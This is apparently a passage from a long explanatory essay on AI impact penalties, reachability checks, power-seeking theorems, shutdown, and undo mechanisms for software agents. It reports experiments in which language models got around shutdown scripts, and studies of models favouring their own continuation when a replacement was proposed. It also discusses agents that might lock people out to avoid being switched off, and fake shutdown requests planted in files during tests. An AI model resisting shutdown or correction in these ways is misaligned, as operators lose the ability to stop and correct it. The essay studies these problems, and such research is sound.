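Turner disagreed, because the penalty is relative to a baseline. If doing nothing would leave 1,000 states within reach, the agent is penalized for losing access to any of them but gets no credit for gaining access to 1,000 more. Some variants would penalize it for the extra 1,000. Turner saw nothing in the theorems to suggest that either relative reachability or AUP was particularly bad in this respect.

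Turner is right that the formula never rewards an agent for going beyond the baseline, but the listener's point still holds for choices that leave the agent below it. Suppose one way of doing a job cuts off the agent's access to 300 of the 1,000 states, and another cuts off only 50 because the agent first locks everyone else out of the room. The truncated penalty is lower for the second plan, so it can favor the more controlling of two plans without directly rewarding the agent for gathering power.

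Interference is the clearest case. In the sushi conveyor belt test, the agent could reach its goal just as quickly without touching the customer's dish, but with the starting state as the baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility led it to take the dish. Agents with either penalty scored 0 on a scale where 1 is ideal, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Krakovna and colleagues found little difference between truncated and absolute penalties. Turner and colleagues saw the same fault when AUP with a starting-state baseline made the agent block a pallet on its way to a person.

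Krakovna warned that this interference could become much more serious than taking someone's lunch. If designers don't remove the motive to interfere, she said, an agent may have a reason to gain control of its environment so that it can keep things stable and stop people from eliminating options. People eliminate options all the time by eating food, demolishing buildings and signing contracts, and a capable agent could prevent far more of this than a weak one.

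With an inaction baseline, the agent has nothing to protect, and taking the dish counts mostly as a gain. An advantage of counting gains is that an absolute penalty discourages taking the dish, while a truncated penalty does not.

### How the penalty fades as power grows

The 2020 proposal was for a hypothetical agent that could instantly work out the best policy for any goal. Turner first considered a single auxiliary goal, survival, which gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is switched on. Survival is a good proxy for power, because most ways of becoming hard to stop also make the agent more likely to stay on. But an agent might find a way to become much better at its own task while barely changing its survival score. Turner therefore used the agent's own task reward as the auxiliary goal. An agent seeks power to do better at its task, so the formula would penalize it for becoming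 better able to do that task.

Turner then noticed a problem with the scaling term. A superintelligent agent might be kept in a box, an isolated computer with very limited connections to the outside. Its attainable utility is the most it could achieve by acting as well as possible, including by escaping. If an escape attempt would probably succeed, the box hardly lowers the agent's attainable utility. Turner asked whether anything short of switching such an agent off would change its attainable utility much.

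This *saturation* is similar to what happened with the vase. The score is a maximum over everything the agent could do, so few events change it much when the agent already has enough good options. If *q* is what the agent could attain after doing nothing, as a share of the most anyone could attain, the largest possible gain is 1 − *q*. Dividing by the scaling term gives at most (1 − *q*)/*q*, which is 4 when *q* is 0.2 and about 0.03 when *q* is 0.97.

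Turner suspected the last gains in power would be the most dangerous. An agent might get from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions. Getting from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably mean taking power away from people. The original formula gives scaled changes of 0.8 for the first step and 0.1 for the second, so the second step gets an eighth of the first step's penalty.

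Turner's repair was to divide by the *disadvantage of inaction*, which is how much worse the agent would do by taking the no-op now than by taking its best action. After some other changes, the penalty became

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s_\varnothing)],\,0\big)}{V^*_R(s) - Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

$s_a$ is the state that follows action *a*, and $s_\varnothing$ is the state that follows the no-op. The numerator leaves out the reward for the current step, because Turner wanted the agent to be free to earn reward as long as it didn't become more able to earn reward later. It also leaves out losses, because a cautious plan often gives up some of what the agent could have attained.

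The numbers in this table are invented. They ignore discounting and any reward for the current step.

| Attainable after no-op | Attainable after the action | Attainable after the best action | Change divided by the old scaling term | Change divided by the disadvantage of inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

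With the old scaling, the agent that goes from 0.97 to 0.99 incurs about a hundredth of the penalty of the agent that goes from 0.2 to 0.6. The agent at 0.97 has less to gain, but its penalty per unit of improvement is still about a fifth of the other agent's. With the new scaling, both agents incur the full penalty, because each takes the action that increases its power the most.

The repair makes the penalty depend on how close an action comes to the best available one, regardless of how large the gain is. An agent whose best action would raise its attainable utility from 0.5000 to 0.5001, such as an office assistant opening the right folder, also scores 1.00 for taking it.

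Krakovna objected that a formula like this sets the task reward and the penalty directly against each other. She expected the agent either to do nothing or to pursue its reward as if there were no penalty, depending on the value of λ. She also noted that the only test so far had been in the off-switch gridworld. She wanted to see a test in which the agent had to put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world. With a bad penalty, the agent would either do nothing or take over.

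Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher and a coauthor of the power-seeking theorems, doubted that the underlying idea was clear and asked how an agent could optimize for something without becoming more able to optimize for it. Turner compared it to telling a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips this month without upgrading the machines. Shah replied that the instruction makes sense only because it names the forbidden upgrades, and even then it is unclear whether the manager may repair a broken machine, lengthen the working day or switch to better steel. Turner granted that these were good questions and the equations did not work as well as hoped.

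Penalties of this kind can also miss power held by other systems that the agent has built.

A formula without these faults would still need a weight that sets how much the penalty counts. By the time of the AXRP interview, Turner had become pessimistic about relying on impact penalties for very advanced AI, partly because competition would push companies to allow a little more impact whenever that got more out of their systems. With many companies making that choice separately, Turner expected someone to go too far. The dissertation states that it offers no method that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

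### Whose power the penalty protects

Shah's main objection would apply even if the formula measured the agent's power perfectly. It runs as follows.

1. An event matters to someone to the extent that it changes their ability to get what they want.
2. To protect people by limiting an AI system's impact, designers therefore need to penalize it for changing *people's* ability to get what they want.
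3. The system's goal differs from theirs. Otherwise there would be no need for a penalty.
4. The penalty limits changes in the system's ability to pursue its own goal. Why should that keep people able to pursue theirs?

Turner answers with the conjecture about power. If an agent's power stays low, it can't do much to anyone, so people can pursue their goals about as well as they could without it. Shah accepted that keeping the agent's power low would probably work. But he did not believe that penalizing changes in the agent's ability to pursue its own goal would keep its power low, unless the penalty was so heavy that the agent did nothing.

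The answer works best if one side can gain power only at the other's expense. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a counterexample in which friends ordering pizza are so deferential that any of them could get any toppings by asking. Each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney thinks that power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. In a conflict like that, limiting the agent's power does protect people. But if power isn't always rivalrous, people can presumably also lose it without the agent gaining any.

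Krakovna's counterexample describes a loss of this kind. An AI system in a laboratory is assigned to design new viruses, and one of them escapes by accident and kills most people. The pandemic doesn't help the system design viruses, so the system gains no power from it. Turner's revised penalty would discourage the system from reading biology textbooks, because that would make it better at its task, but not from letting the virus out. Krakovna added that pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change could all be catastrophic without anyone taking over the world.

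Krakovna was answering Turner's suggestion that a very intelligent system might do harm mainly by seeking power. Turner had reasoned that such a system would realize breaking vases gets it into trouble, and would avoid breaking them as long as people had power over it. This is plausible for deliberate damage that people would notice, but it doesn't cover accidents like the escaped virus. Krakovna said she was not convinced by Turner's conjecture.

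The original AUP formula also counts losses, so it might do better with the virus. If the system relies on people for electricity, repairs and supplies, a pandemic would reduce what it could attain for almost any goal, and the penalty would be high. A more capable system that could run its own laboratory and power plant would lose much less, so here too the check gives less protection against it.

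Some harms cause almost no gain or loss in what the agent can reach. Suppose a household robot with a long arm moves the everyday dishes to the top shelf, where a resident who uses a wheelchair can't reach them. The robot can put them back in two steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reachability of the old arrangement falls from 1 to 0.98, and the robot can't reach any state it couldn't reach before. The penalty is about 0.02 at most, whichever version the designer chooses. The resident now has to ask the robot for a plate, but the robot hasn't gained power in the sense that AUP measures.

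### Newer work on the theorems

Work from 2025 and 2026 describes more carefully what the power-seeking theorems establish. Tarsney proves that power is a useful means for agents with randomly chosen goals when one situation offers everything another does and more. But most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney shows that in those cases no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what such agents will prefer without more information about how their goals arise.

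The proof compares two kinds of control over ten possible outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3 in 12, leaving each of the others at 1 in 12. An agent that is happy with anything except one bad outcome values the first option at 1 and the second at 0.92, while an agent that wants exactly one outcome values them at 0.11 and 0.25.

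This is a problem for AUP, which reduces power to one number. Moving from the second option to the first is a gain for the agent that is easy to please and a loss for the agent that is hard to please. A formula that penalizes only gains would penalize the move only for the easy-to-please agent. The original formula would penalize it for both, but by different amounts. Tarsney adds that the theory predicts behavior better for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, since almost any goal benefits from such power.

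Thorstad (2026) is more skeptical. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that power in the theorems is only the ability to achieve one's goals, so an agent could seek it to help people or save whales. It also objects that the theorems count possible goals without weighting them by how likely training is to produce them. There are many more ways to harm an old woman crossing the street than to help her, but it isn't luck that most people wouldn't rob her. Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), objects that the agents in the theorems are supposed to be clever enough to overpower humanity, yet are modeled as very simple minds using basic reinforcement learning.

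Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only count sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor going there. If real agents would go, designers could easily contain them. But if agents would recognize that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do. Relative reachability has a similar weakness because it gives every state equal weight, so a million sheep-counting states would outweigh everything an agent could do in a kitchen.

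If Thorstad is right, the catastrophic convergence conjecture loses much of its support, and there is less reason to build a safety method around power. Reachability checks would still have the same weaknesses, because neither the robot that put the dishes out of reach nor the one that broke the vase was seeking power.

It is unclear how much of the theory applies to today's systems. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends the theorems within their assumptions but stresses that they cover most, not all, reward functions. It leaves open whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable. It also notes that Turner no longer thinks trained systems optimize their reward.

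Turner has since attached a stronger warning to the 2020 proposal, which treats a reward function as a description of what the agent wants. Turner now calls this a misconception. In the newer view, reward is part of the training process. It strengthens some of a system's developing habits and dispositions, much as a learning rate sets how strongly each example changes the system, and the trained system may not care about reward at all.

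This problem affects any penalty that changes the reward. Subtracting an AUP penalty from the reward during training may produce a system that avoids gaining power, or one that has learned to avoid only the particular actions that lowered its reward. A separate filter could estimate the agent's reach before each action and block actions with a high penalty. This would avoid the problem because the filter doesn't depend on what the agent has learned to pursue. But if the filter scored reach the same way AUP does, it would still let the robot put the dishes on the top shelf.

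## Shutting down an agent that is needed for the undo

When a household robot puts the plates on a shelf that a resident can't reach, the resident can still get one by asking it, but only until someone switches the robot off.

The same problem is more serious in an industrial plant. Suppose an AI agent takes over a chemical plant where the staff used to operate the valves from a manual control panel. The agent removes the panel to make room for its own equipment. It could reinstall the panel in three steps because it controls the maintenance robots and has the wiring plans, but the staff could not reinstall it at all.

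With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent's own check gives the old arrangement a reachability of 0.99³, or about 0.97, so the unreachability penalty for removing the panel is only about 0.03. If the staff switch the agent off, nobody can put the panel back, and the reachability drops to 0. The agent has concealed nothing, and if the staff had asked, it could truthfully have said that it was able to restore the panel.

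### The score assumes an agent that keeps running

Krakovna and colleagues use the no-op, which amounts to switching the agent off for one step, only to set the baseline. They still calculate reachability scores as if the agent were running and following its best policy, so even with this baseline, the scores don't show how people would manage without the agent. In the plant, the best policy is to start reinstalling the panel at once and continue until it is done.

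To score the plant with the agent off for good, replace the maximum with a single policy that takes the no-op at every step:

$$R_{\text{off}}(x;y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\varnothing(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $N_\varnothing(x;y)$ is the number of steps until state *y* comes about if the agent never acts again. Anything the staff do in the meantime still counts, because they are part of the environment. Permanent inaction is also one of the policies in the original maximum, so for any two states

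$$R(x;y) \ge R_{\text{off}}(x;y)$$

The difference between the two scores measures how much the undo depends on the agent. It is 0.97 for the panel and close to 0 for a drawer that the agent left open and the staff will soon push shut. Giving the agent new actions can raise R but leaves R_off unchanged, so for a given change the difference grows or stays the same as the agent becomes more capable.

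R_off still measures only what people would do by default, so it can miss things they could recover. It would also be 0 if the staff could rebuild the panel in a week but saw no reason to.

### Existence, resources and cooperation

The panel can come back only if a working copy of the agent is running, has the means to do the job, and does what the staff ask. The formula for R treats all three conditions as certain.

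The agent can become unavailable for reasons unrelated to the plant. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how, on June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages and made Fable 5 available worldwide again on July 1. A plant that relied on Fable 5 to reinstall its panel could have been unable to do so for almost three weeks. A second copy of the model on another server would not have helped, because the order covered every copy.

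An agent can also be running and willing to carry out the undo but lack the resources. Perez lists six places where someone can halt an agentic system: the model, its interfaces to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Cutting the interfaces leaves the model intact but removes its access to the maintenance robots. Different companies often control these places, so the plant's owner may be unable to guarantee the agent what it needs. Halting the system at any of them does not reverse the changes it has already made.

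The agent may fail to cooperate even when it is running and has everything it needs. R describes what the best policy for restoring the panel would achieve, but the agent may be following a different one. It may put the production target first, doubt that the request comes from anyone with authority, or have a fault that makes it misread what the staff want.

Suppose the agent has a 90 percent chance of still running when the staff need it, a 90 percent chance of having its resources if it is running, and a 90 percent chance of cooperating if it has those resources. The score then falls from 0.97 to 0.71. These figures are invented, but averages like them would probably be too optimistic, because the staff are most likely to want the panel back when something has gone wrong with the agent. By then they may already have switched it off, cut its access or stopped trusting it.

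### How shutdown becomes the irreversible act

The agent's check spreads the loss of the panel over two events.

| State of the plant | Reachability of the old arrangement | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Panel in place, agent running | 1 | |
| Panel removed, agent running | 0.97 | −0.03 |
| Panel removed, agent off | 0 | −0.97 |

By this measure, the staff do more than thirty times as much damage by switching the agent off as the agent did by removing the panel. If they had switched it off a day earlier, while the panel was still in place, the score would have stayed at 1. Removing the panel made shutdown harmful, but most of the measured loss appears when the staff switch the agent off.

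The loss is real, because a chemical plant that suddenly has no working controls is dangerous, and an agent would have good reason to hesitate before leaving it in that condition. Perez contrasts process plants, which need to be shut down in a particular sequence, with escalators, which anyone can stop by pressing a button, generally safely. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk AI system "in a safe state", but Perez finds that the Act doesn't define such a state. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

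*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that if a service has to continue, a trusted replacement should take over before the agent stops. That is sensible while a replacement exists. In the plant, following this advice would mean keeping the agent running until it had reinstalled the panel, so the staff would need the agent they were trying to stop to cooperate.

### Which baselines give a reason to resist

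Suppose a rule requires the starting state to always remain at least 0.9 reachable, and the state description covers only the plant's equipment. On the first day, the agent can let the staff switch it off without breaking the rule, because the panel is still there. The rule then allows the agent to remove the panel. After that, a shutdown would break the rule, so the agent has a new reason to prevent one even though its goals haven't changed.

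The agent could also keep to the rule by reinstalling the panel and then allowing the shutdown. The staff would want this if they had given a few minutes' notice. In an emergency they would want the agent off immediately, and even a short delay could be harmful. Staying on satisfies the rule equally well and lets the agent keep collecting its task reward.

A penalty with the same baseline has a similar effect if it continues after shutdown. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 1 at every future step adds up to 100, while a penalty of 0.03 adds up to about 3. An agent that counts both totals would put some effort into staying on. But in many training environments, shutdown ends the episode, so later events don't affect the agent's total. The penalty then gives the agent no reason to resist shutdown or to put the panel back before it stops.

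The inaction baseline gives the same result in this example. If the agent had never acted, the panel would still be in place, so shutting the agent down after it removes the panel makes the baseline state unreachable.

Under stepwise inaction, the penalty for merely allowing a shutdown is 0, whether or not the panel is there. The agent takes the no-op while someone presses the switch, and the baseline is also the result of taking the no-op, so the formula compares a state with itself.

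This works only if somebody else carries out the shutdown. Many software agents stop by issuing a command, which counts as an action. The formula would compare that action with waiting one step, after which the agent would still be running. Issuing the command lowers the reachability of the old arrangement from 0.97 to 0, so this agent would do better to wait for someone else to shut it down.

On its own, stepwise inaction also does little to discourage an agent from preventing a shutdown that is more than one step away. Suppose staff announce that they will switch the agent off in five minutes. It can disable the switch now, or wait one step and disable it then. Attainable utility assumes the best behavior after the first step, so the two options have nearly the same value. Turner pointed out that comparing an action with a single step of inaction therefore gives almost no penalty for preventing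 such a shutdown. Turner's revised AUP formula addresses this by scaling the change in attainable utility by the disadvantage of inaction. The agent then incurs a large penalty for following its best plan closely, even when its attainable utility barely changes.

Turner and colleagues work through a case of the original formula with one auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on. The agent will be shut down unless it disables the off-switch within two steps. Disabling it at once is worth 1/(1 − γ), and waiting one step first is worth γ/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.996, the value used in their experiments, these are 250 and 249. The penalty before scaling is therefore 1, whereas comparing with actually being off would have made it 250.

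Their remedy is to look further ahead. The formula compares what happens if the agent disables the switch and then does nothing for several steps with what happens if it does nothing throughout. Doing nothing throughout ends in shutdown, so the difference is large. This works only if the comparison extends past the moment of shutdown. In their experiments it covered nine steps, which would miss a shutdown due in five minutes if the agent acted once a second.

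### Results from the off-switch gridworld

Researchers have tested several of these designs in a small world of about 19 states. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. An off switch ends the episode after two steps, before the agent can reach the goal, unless the agent disables the switch by touching it. The best outcome is therefore for the agent to leave the switch alone and fail at its task.

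| Penalty | Baseline | What happened to the switch | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Starting state or inaction | Left alone | Krakovna and colleagues |
| Relative reachability or attainable utility, losses only | Starting state | Left alone | Krakovna and colleagues |
| Relative reachability or attainable utility, losses only | Inaction | Disabled | Krakovna and colleagues |
| Relative reachability or attainable utility, gains and losses | Starting state or inaction | Left alone | Krakovna and colleagues |
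| AUP, gains and losses | Starting state | Disabled unless λ was above 1 | Turner and colleagues |
| AUP looking one step ahead | Stepwise inaction | Disabled unless λ was above 1 | Turner and colleagues |
| AUP looking several steps ahead | Stepwise inaction | Left alone | Turner and colleagues |
| AUP looking several steps ahead, losses only | Stepwise inaction | Disabled | Turner and colleagues |
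| Revised AUP, gains only | Stepwise inaction | Disabled unless λ was above 0.125 | Turner |

Penalties that count only losses of reachability work poorly when the baseline includes the shutdown. If the agent had done nothing, it would have been off and unable to reach anything, so it loses nothing by staying on. The penalty neither encourages nor discourages the agent from disabling the switch, so whether it does so depends on the task reward.

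When the weight λ is above 1, the original one-step AUP agent leaves the switch alone because the goal is not worth reaching, rather than because disabling the switch carries a large penalty. Reaching the goal ends the episode, and after that the agent can collect nothing for any auxiliary goal. The formula gives a penalty of λ for this, so reaching the goal is worth 1 − λ, which is negative, and the agent has no use for disabling the switch.

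Turner's revised formula penalizes the agent for following the best plan on the way to the goal, but not for finishing the task. The penalty per step is generally at most the weight, λ. At λ = 0.125, eight steps with the full penalty would cancel a reward of 1. The lower threshold gives designers a wider range of weights at which the agent leaves the switch alone. But the revised penalty also works by outweighing the reward for the whole plan, so a larger task reward would need a larger weight.

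The two groups disagree about the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that their agents spared the switch because disabling it is irreversible. They also report choosing the best-performing penalty weight for each design in each environment, whereas Turner and colleagues used a weight of 0.67 by default. The choice of weight may explain the difference, since Turner and colleagues' starting-state agent also spared the switch at weights above 1.

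The results also depend on how a test represents shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues note that their pattern of results does not hold in another gridworld, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

These experiments test whether an agent will give up a task, but not whether it will give up its ability to undo something, because nothing in the off-switch world needs repair after the agent stops. A capable agent in the plant also wouldn't have to break the switch to prevent the staff from turning it off. It could lock the door to the switch room, which would add about 0.01 to an unreachability penalty because the agent could unlock the door in one step.

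### How language models respond to shutdown requests

Researchers have been testing how language models behave when someone tries to shut them down. These experiments can show how far people can count on a model to cooperate when they want it to stop. They do not test reachability checks, because the models had no penalty for making states harder to reach and nobody needed them to undo anything.

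*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown and kept solving problems in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2 percent or less for the OpenAI models, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent.

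Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes such behavior to conflicting instructions. In a similar test, the company's researchers counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as compliant only if its next action triggered the shutdown. It complied in 7 percent of runs with no advance instruction, in 84 percent when they had told it to comply, and in all 1,000 runs when they made clear that shutdown took priority. The rate stayed at 100 percent when they told the model they would wipe it and replace it with a newer one. It also complied every time when the shutdown request came after it had finished its task.

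A commenter objected that the model had still worked out that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing, and had acted on that. Clear instructions may override this reasoning in one test, but nobody can write them for every situation. Another replied that a drive to finish the task at hand explains the results, and that they are not evidence of a general drive to survive. The distinction matters for predicting what future models will do, but it matters less to the plant's staff in an emergency, because they can't stop the agent even if it is only staying on to finish a production run.

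Rates are much lower in a more recent and much larger set of tests. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into recordings of software agents at work and asked seven models to continue from there. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 percent of cases, depending on the source of the recordings. The highest single rate was 11.7 percent, for Qwen 3.8 27B, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 percent.

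Some models refused or asked for a delay even after confirming that the request was genuine. Kimi K3 once asked to postpone a shutdown because it had finished a fix but not submitted it. An agent that asked to reinstall the panel before stopping would give a similar and possibly better reason.

When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, most models complied less often. The researchers also hid fake shutdown requests in files the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fakes, and Qwen stopped for none. If only the agent can run the plant, stopping for anyone who asks is also dangerous. The tests measure only how a model responds to a shutdown request, so a model that persuaded its operators never to send one would get a perfect score.

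*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) tested 23 models for bias in decisions about replacement. Each model judged the same benchmark results for a deployed system and a slightly better candidate twice, once as the deployed system and once as the candidate. Thirteen models contradicted themselves in more than 40 percent of cases, keeping the deployed system when they played that role and recommending the candidate when they played the candidate. Rates across all 23 models ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4.

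Migliarini and colleagues interpret this as self-preservation, though a model might be arguing for whichever side it has been given. When they played the deployed system, the biased models often cited switching costs that were not in the data. The agent in the plant could cite real switching costs, because it created them when it removed the panel.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed studies found up to August 2025 and rated self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the behavior. It rests on two studies that placed models in artificial crises, where the models may have been playing a role or following instructions. Neither study looked for slower forms of self-preservation, such as acquiring resources or acting long in advance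 to prevent a shutdown.

Even if the agent obeyed every shutdown request immediately, the plant's staff would still have no control panel, because stopping the agent does not restore the panel. These experiments measure only whether a model stops.

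## Software agents that can undo their own actions

Software is easier to restore to an earlier state than a control panel, because a computer can copy a file exactly and restore the copy in under a second. Reachability checks should therefore work best for agents that edit files, update databases and book flights. Developers have begun building such checks into the programs that connect language models to tools. Most tests so far use simulated customers or made-up files, but there is also a growing record of real accidents.

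Even in software, someone can undo an action only if there is a saved copy or some other way back, and they know about it and have permission to use it. The agent may meet all these conditions while the people affected meet none, or the other way round.

### How a software agent undoes something

Suppose an agent at a small theater has to move a performance to another night. It edits the shared schedule, gives a technician access to the lighting system for the new date, cancels the catering and emails the ticket holders.

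The program that runs the agent can save a copy of the schedule, called a *snapshot*, before the edit and restore it later. Granting access to the lighting system has an *inverse action*, because the agent can revoke that access. Cancelling the catering has no exact inverse. The theater can order it again but still has to pay the cancellation fee, so the second order is *compensation*. The emails can't be unsent, so the program can only use an *approval gate*, which blocks the agent from sending them until somebody agrees.

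The easiest thing for an agent to restore is its context, meaning its own working notes. *Revisable by Design* separates this context, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which it can restore only in part. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both together and keeps a record of the failed attempt for the agent to learn from. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent decides when to go back. It has a rollback tool and is instructed to use it, giving a concrete reason, when its current approach is no longer worth continuing. This works well when the agent notices its own mistake, but is less useful when a person finds the mistake a week later, unless that person can also open the snapshots.

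Mechanisms that let agents undo their own actions are still unusual. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Those 27 include systems that only correct the agent's stored memories or back out of a half-finished task. Mechanisms for undoing a completed payment or deletion were even rarer.

### Fixed labels and searches for an inverse

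A gate has to evaluate an action before it happens, and one way to make this possible is to have someone label every tool in advance. *Can You Undo It?*, a November 2026 preprint by Waghmare and Sufi, defines five such labels. They depend on what the *principal* can do, meaning the actor whose authority and means of recovery the label assumes.

| Label | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
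|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Act freely |
| Restorable | A recorded earlier state that the principal can write back | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | No way back and no adequate compensation | Never act without explicit permission |

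An unlabeled tool counts as irreversible unless a trusted description supports a less severe label. Labels can vary with the details of a request, but they don't change just because a more capable agent is using the tool.

The alternative is to look for a way to undo an action when the agent proposes it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does this with a gate that has handwritten rules about what each tool changes and how other tools can reverse it, plus a record of the database's current state. When the agent proposes a change, the gate searches the rules for a sequence of tool calls that would undo it.

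Each step in that sequence gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse keeps the full weight that the rule's author gave it. A step that only compensates loses a share of its weight for whatever it leaves behind, such as a fee. For example, a compensating step with a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. A step scores 0 if it uses up something irreplaceable or sends anything to the outside world. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the gate refuses the action if that score is below 0.80.

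The result is a recovery plan that a person can inspect, which is an advantage over asking a language model for a yes or no. But the gate never carries out the plan or simulates the full state that the action would leave behind, so an approval means only that a recovery plan exists under the rules.

Kang and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, using six agent models. Average task reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. For example, Qwen3-8B's reward on airline tasks rose from 0.35 to 0.46. The stronger agents mostly did worse with the gate. The reward for gpt-oss-120b on retail tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.21, probably because the gate blocked returns and exchanges that customers had asked for.

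It is unclear how much the search contributed to the gains. In one test, Kang and colleagues allowed only exact inverses. The airline rules contain none, so the gate refused nearly every change. Qwen3-8B's reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 under the full set of rules. The task reward also doesn't measure how much harm the gate prevented.

### Would a better search approve more?

The gate in POLAR approves an action if

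$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\;\min_{u \in \pi}\;\phi(u) \ge 0.80$$

Here Π is the set of undo sequences that the search finds, *u* is a step in the sequence π, and φ(*u*) is the score of that step. A better search adds sequences to Π, so the maximum can't fall, just as an agent's reach can't shrink when it gains abilities. If nothing else changes, a better search approves everything the old one approved, and possibly more.

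Suppose the first search finds one way to undo a change to a booking, and its weakest step scores 0.70, so the gate blocks the change. A better search finds another way, with a weakest step of 0.90, and the gate allows the change, even though the customer is no more able to reverse it than before.

This is an inference, because Kang and colleagues varied the threshold but did not compare searches of different quality. Among 996 logged decisions where the search found at least one candidate, the share with an acceptable candidate rose from 71 percent at a threshold of 0.80 to 100 percent at 0.50.

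The gate refused 1,745 actions. In 910 cases it found no inverse, and in 833 the action had an outside effect that the rules treat as final. Only two refusals came from the limit on search depth, so a deeper search would change almost nothing. Improvement would have to come from fuller rules or additional tools.

The rules could realistically become more complete. Kang and colleagues wrote a prompt that asks a language model to draft rules for a new tool from its documentation, although a person must approve each draft before it is used, and the tests did not include this feature. A more capable model might suggest inverses that no human author had thought of. It might also notice side effects that the author had missed, which would make the gate refuse more actions. Kang and colleagues warn that the gate can wrongly approve an action if the rules list a way to reverse it but omit an irreversible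 effect.

More tools are likely too, since coding agents can write scripts of their own, though no script can unsend an email.

Waghmare and Sufi come closer to a test, though they use labels instead of a search. They replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs and counted how often their gate would have required approval. The average was about 1.6 times per ordinary run, which gives developers a reason to look for actions that can proceed without approval. They then assumed that the program could save a private copy of a file before the agent added text to it. Saving a copy lowers the label to "restorable", which eliminated 15 requests for approval.

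Fourteen of the 15 came from runs in which the test designers had planted malicious instructions. Those additions weren't necessarily harmful, since the gate still caught all 29 attack actions that Waghmare and Sufi could identify. But the agent took the same actions with and without the copy, which changed only the means of undoing them. Dropping the request is reasonable if the file's owner can also use the copy.

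### Whose ability the labels describe

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

1. A version history or a copy made beforehand records the earlier state in full.
2. The principal can already write that state back without another person's intervention.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log of everything the agent did might meet the first condition without meeting either of the others.

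The second condition makes the choice of principal important. For example, an agent might be able to make two changes to a company's files. Only the agent has the credential needed to reverse the first. An administrator can reverse the second in a minute from a backup that the agent can't open. If the agent is the principal, the first change is restorable and the second is hard to recover, because recovery takes a human. The agent may then make the first change without asking, even though people depend on it to reverse that change, but has to ask before making the second, which the administrator can reverse without its help. If the administrator is the principal, the first change is hard to recover and the second is restorable.

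POLAR defines reversibility more strictly in terms of what the agent itself can undo. Its guide for writing rules classifies handing a customer over to human staff as an irreversible outside effect, with a score of 0. One version of the gate asks the customer to confirm an action that has no known inverse. Its standard wording is that the action "cannot be safely undone by me", which may be true even when the airline's staff could easily fix the booking. This version accepts a recent "ok" or "please" from the customer as consent, a method that Kang and colleagues have not validated.

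Waghmare and Sufi applied their labels to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. Sufi then reviewed 150 of these tools and rated all but two, which lacked enough evidence. The ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were higher for 67, and were lower for six. A higher rating means a tool's actions are harder to undo.

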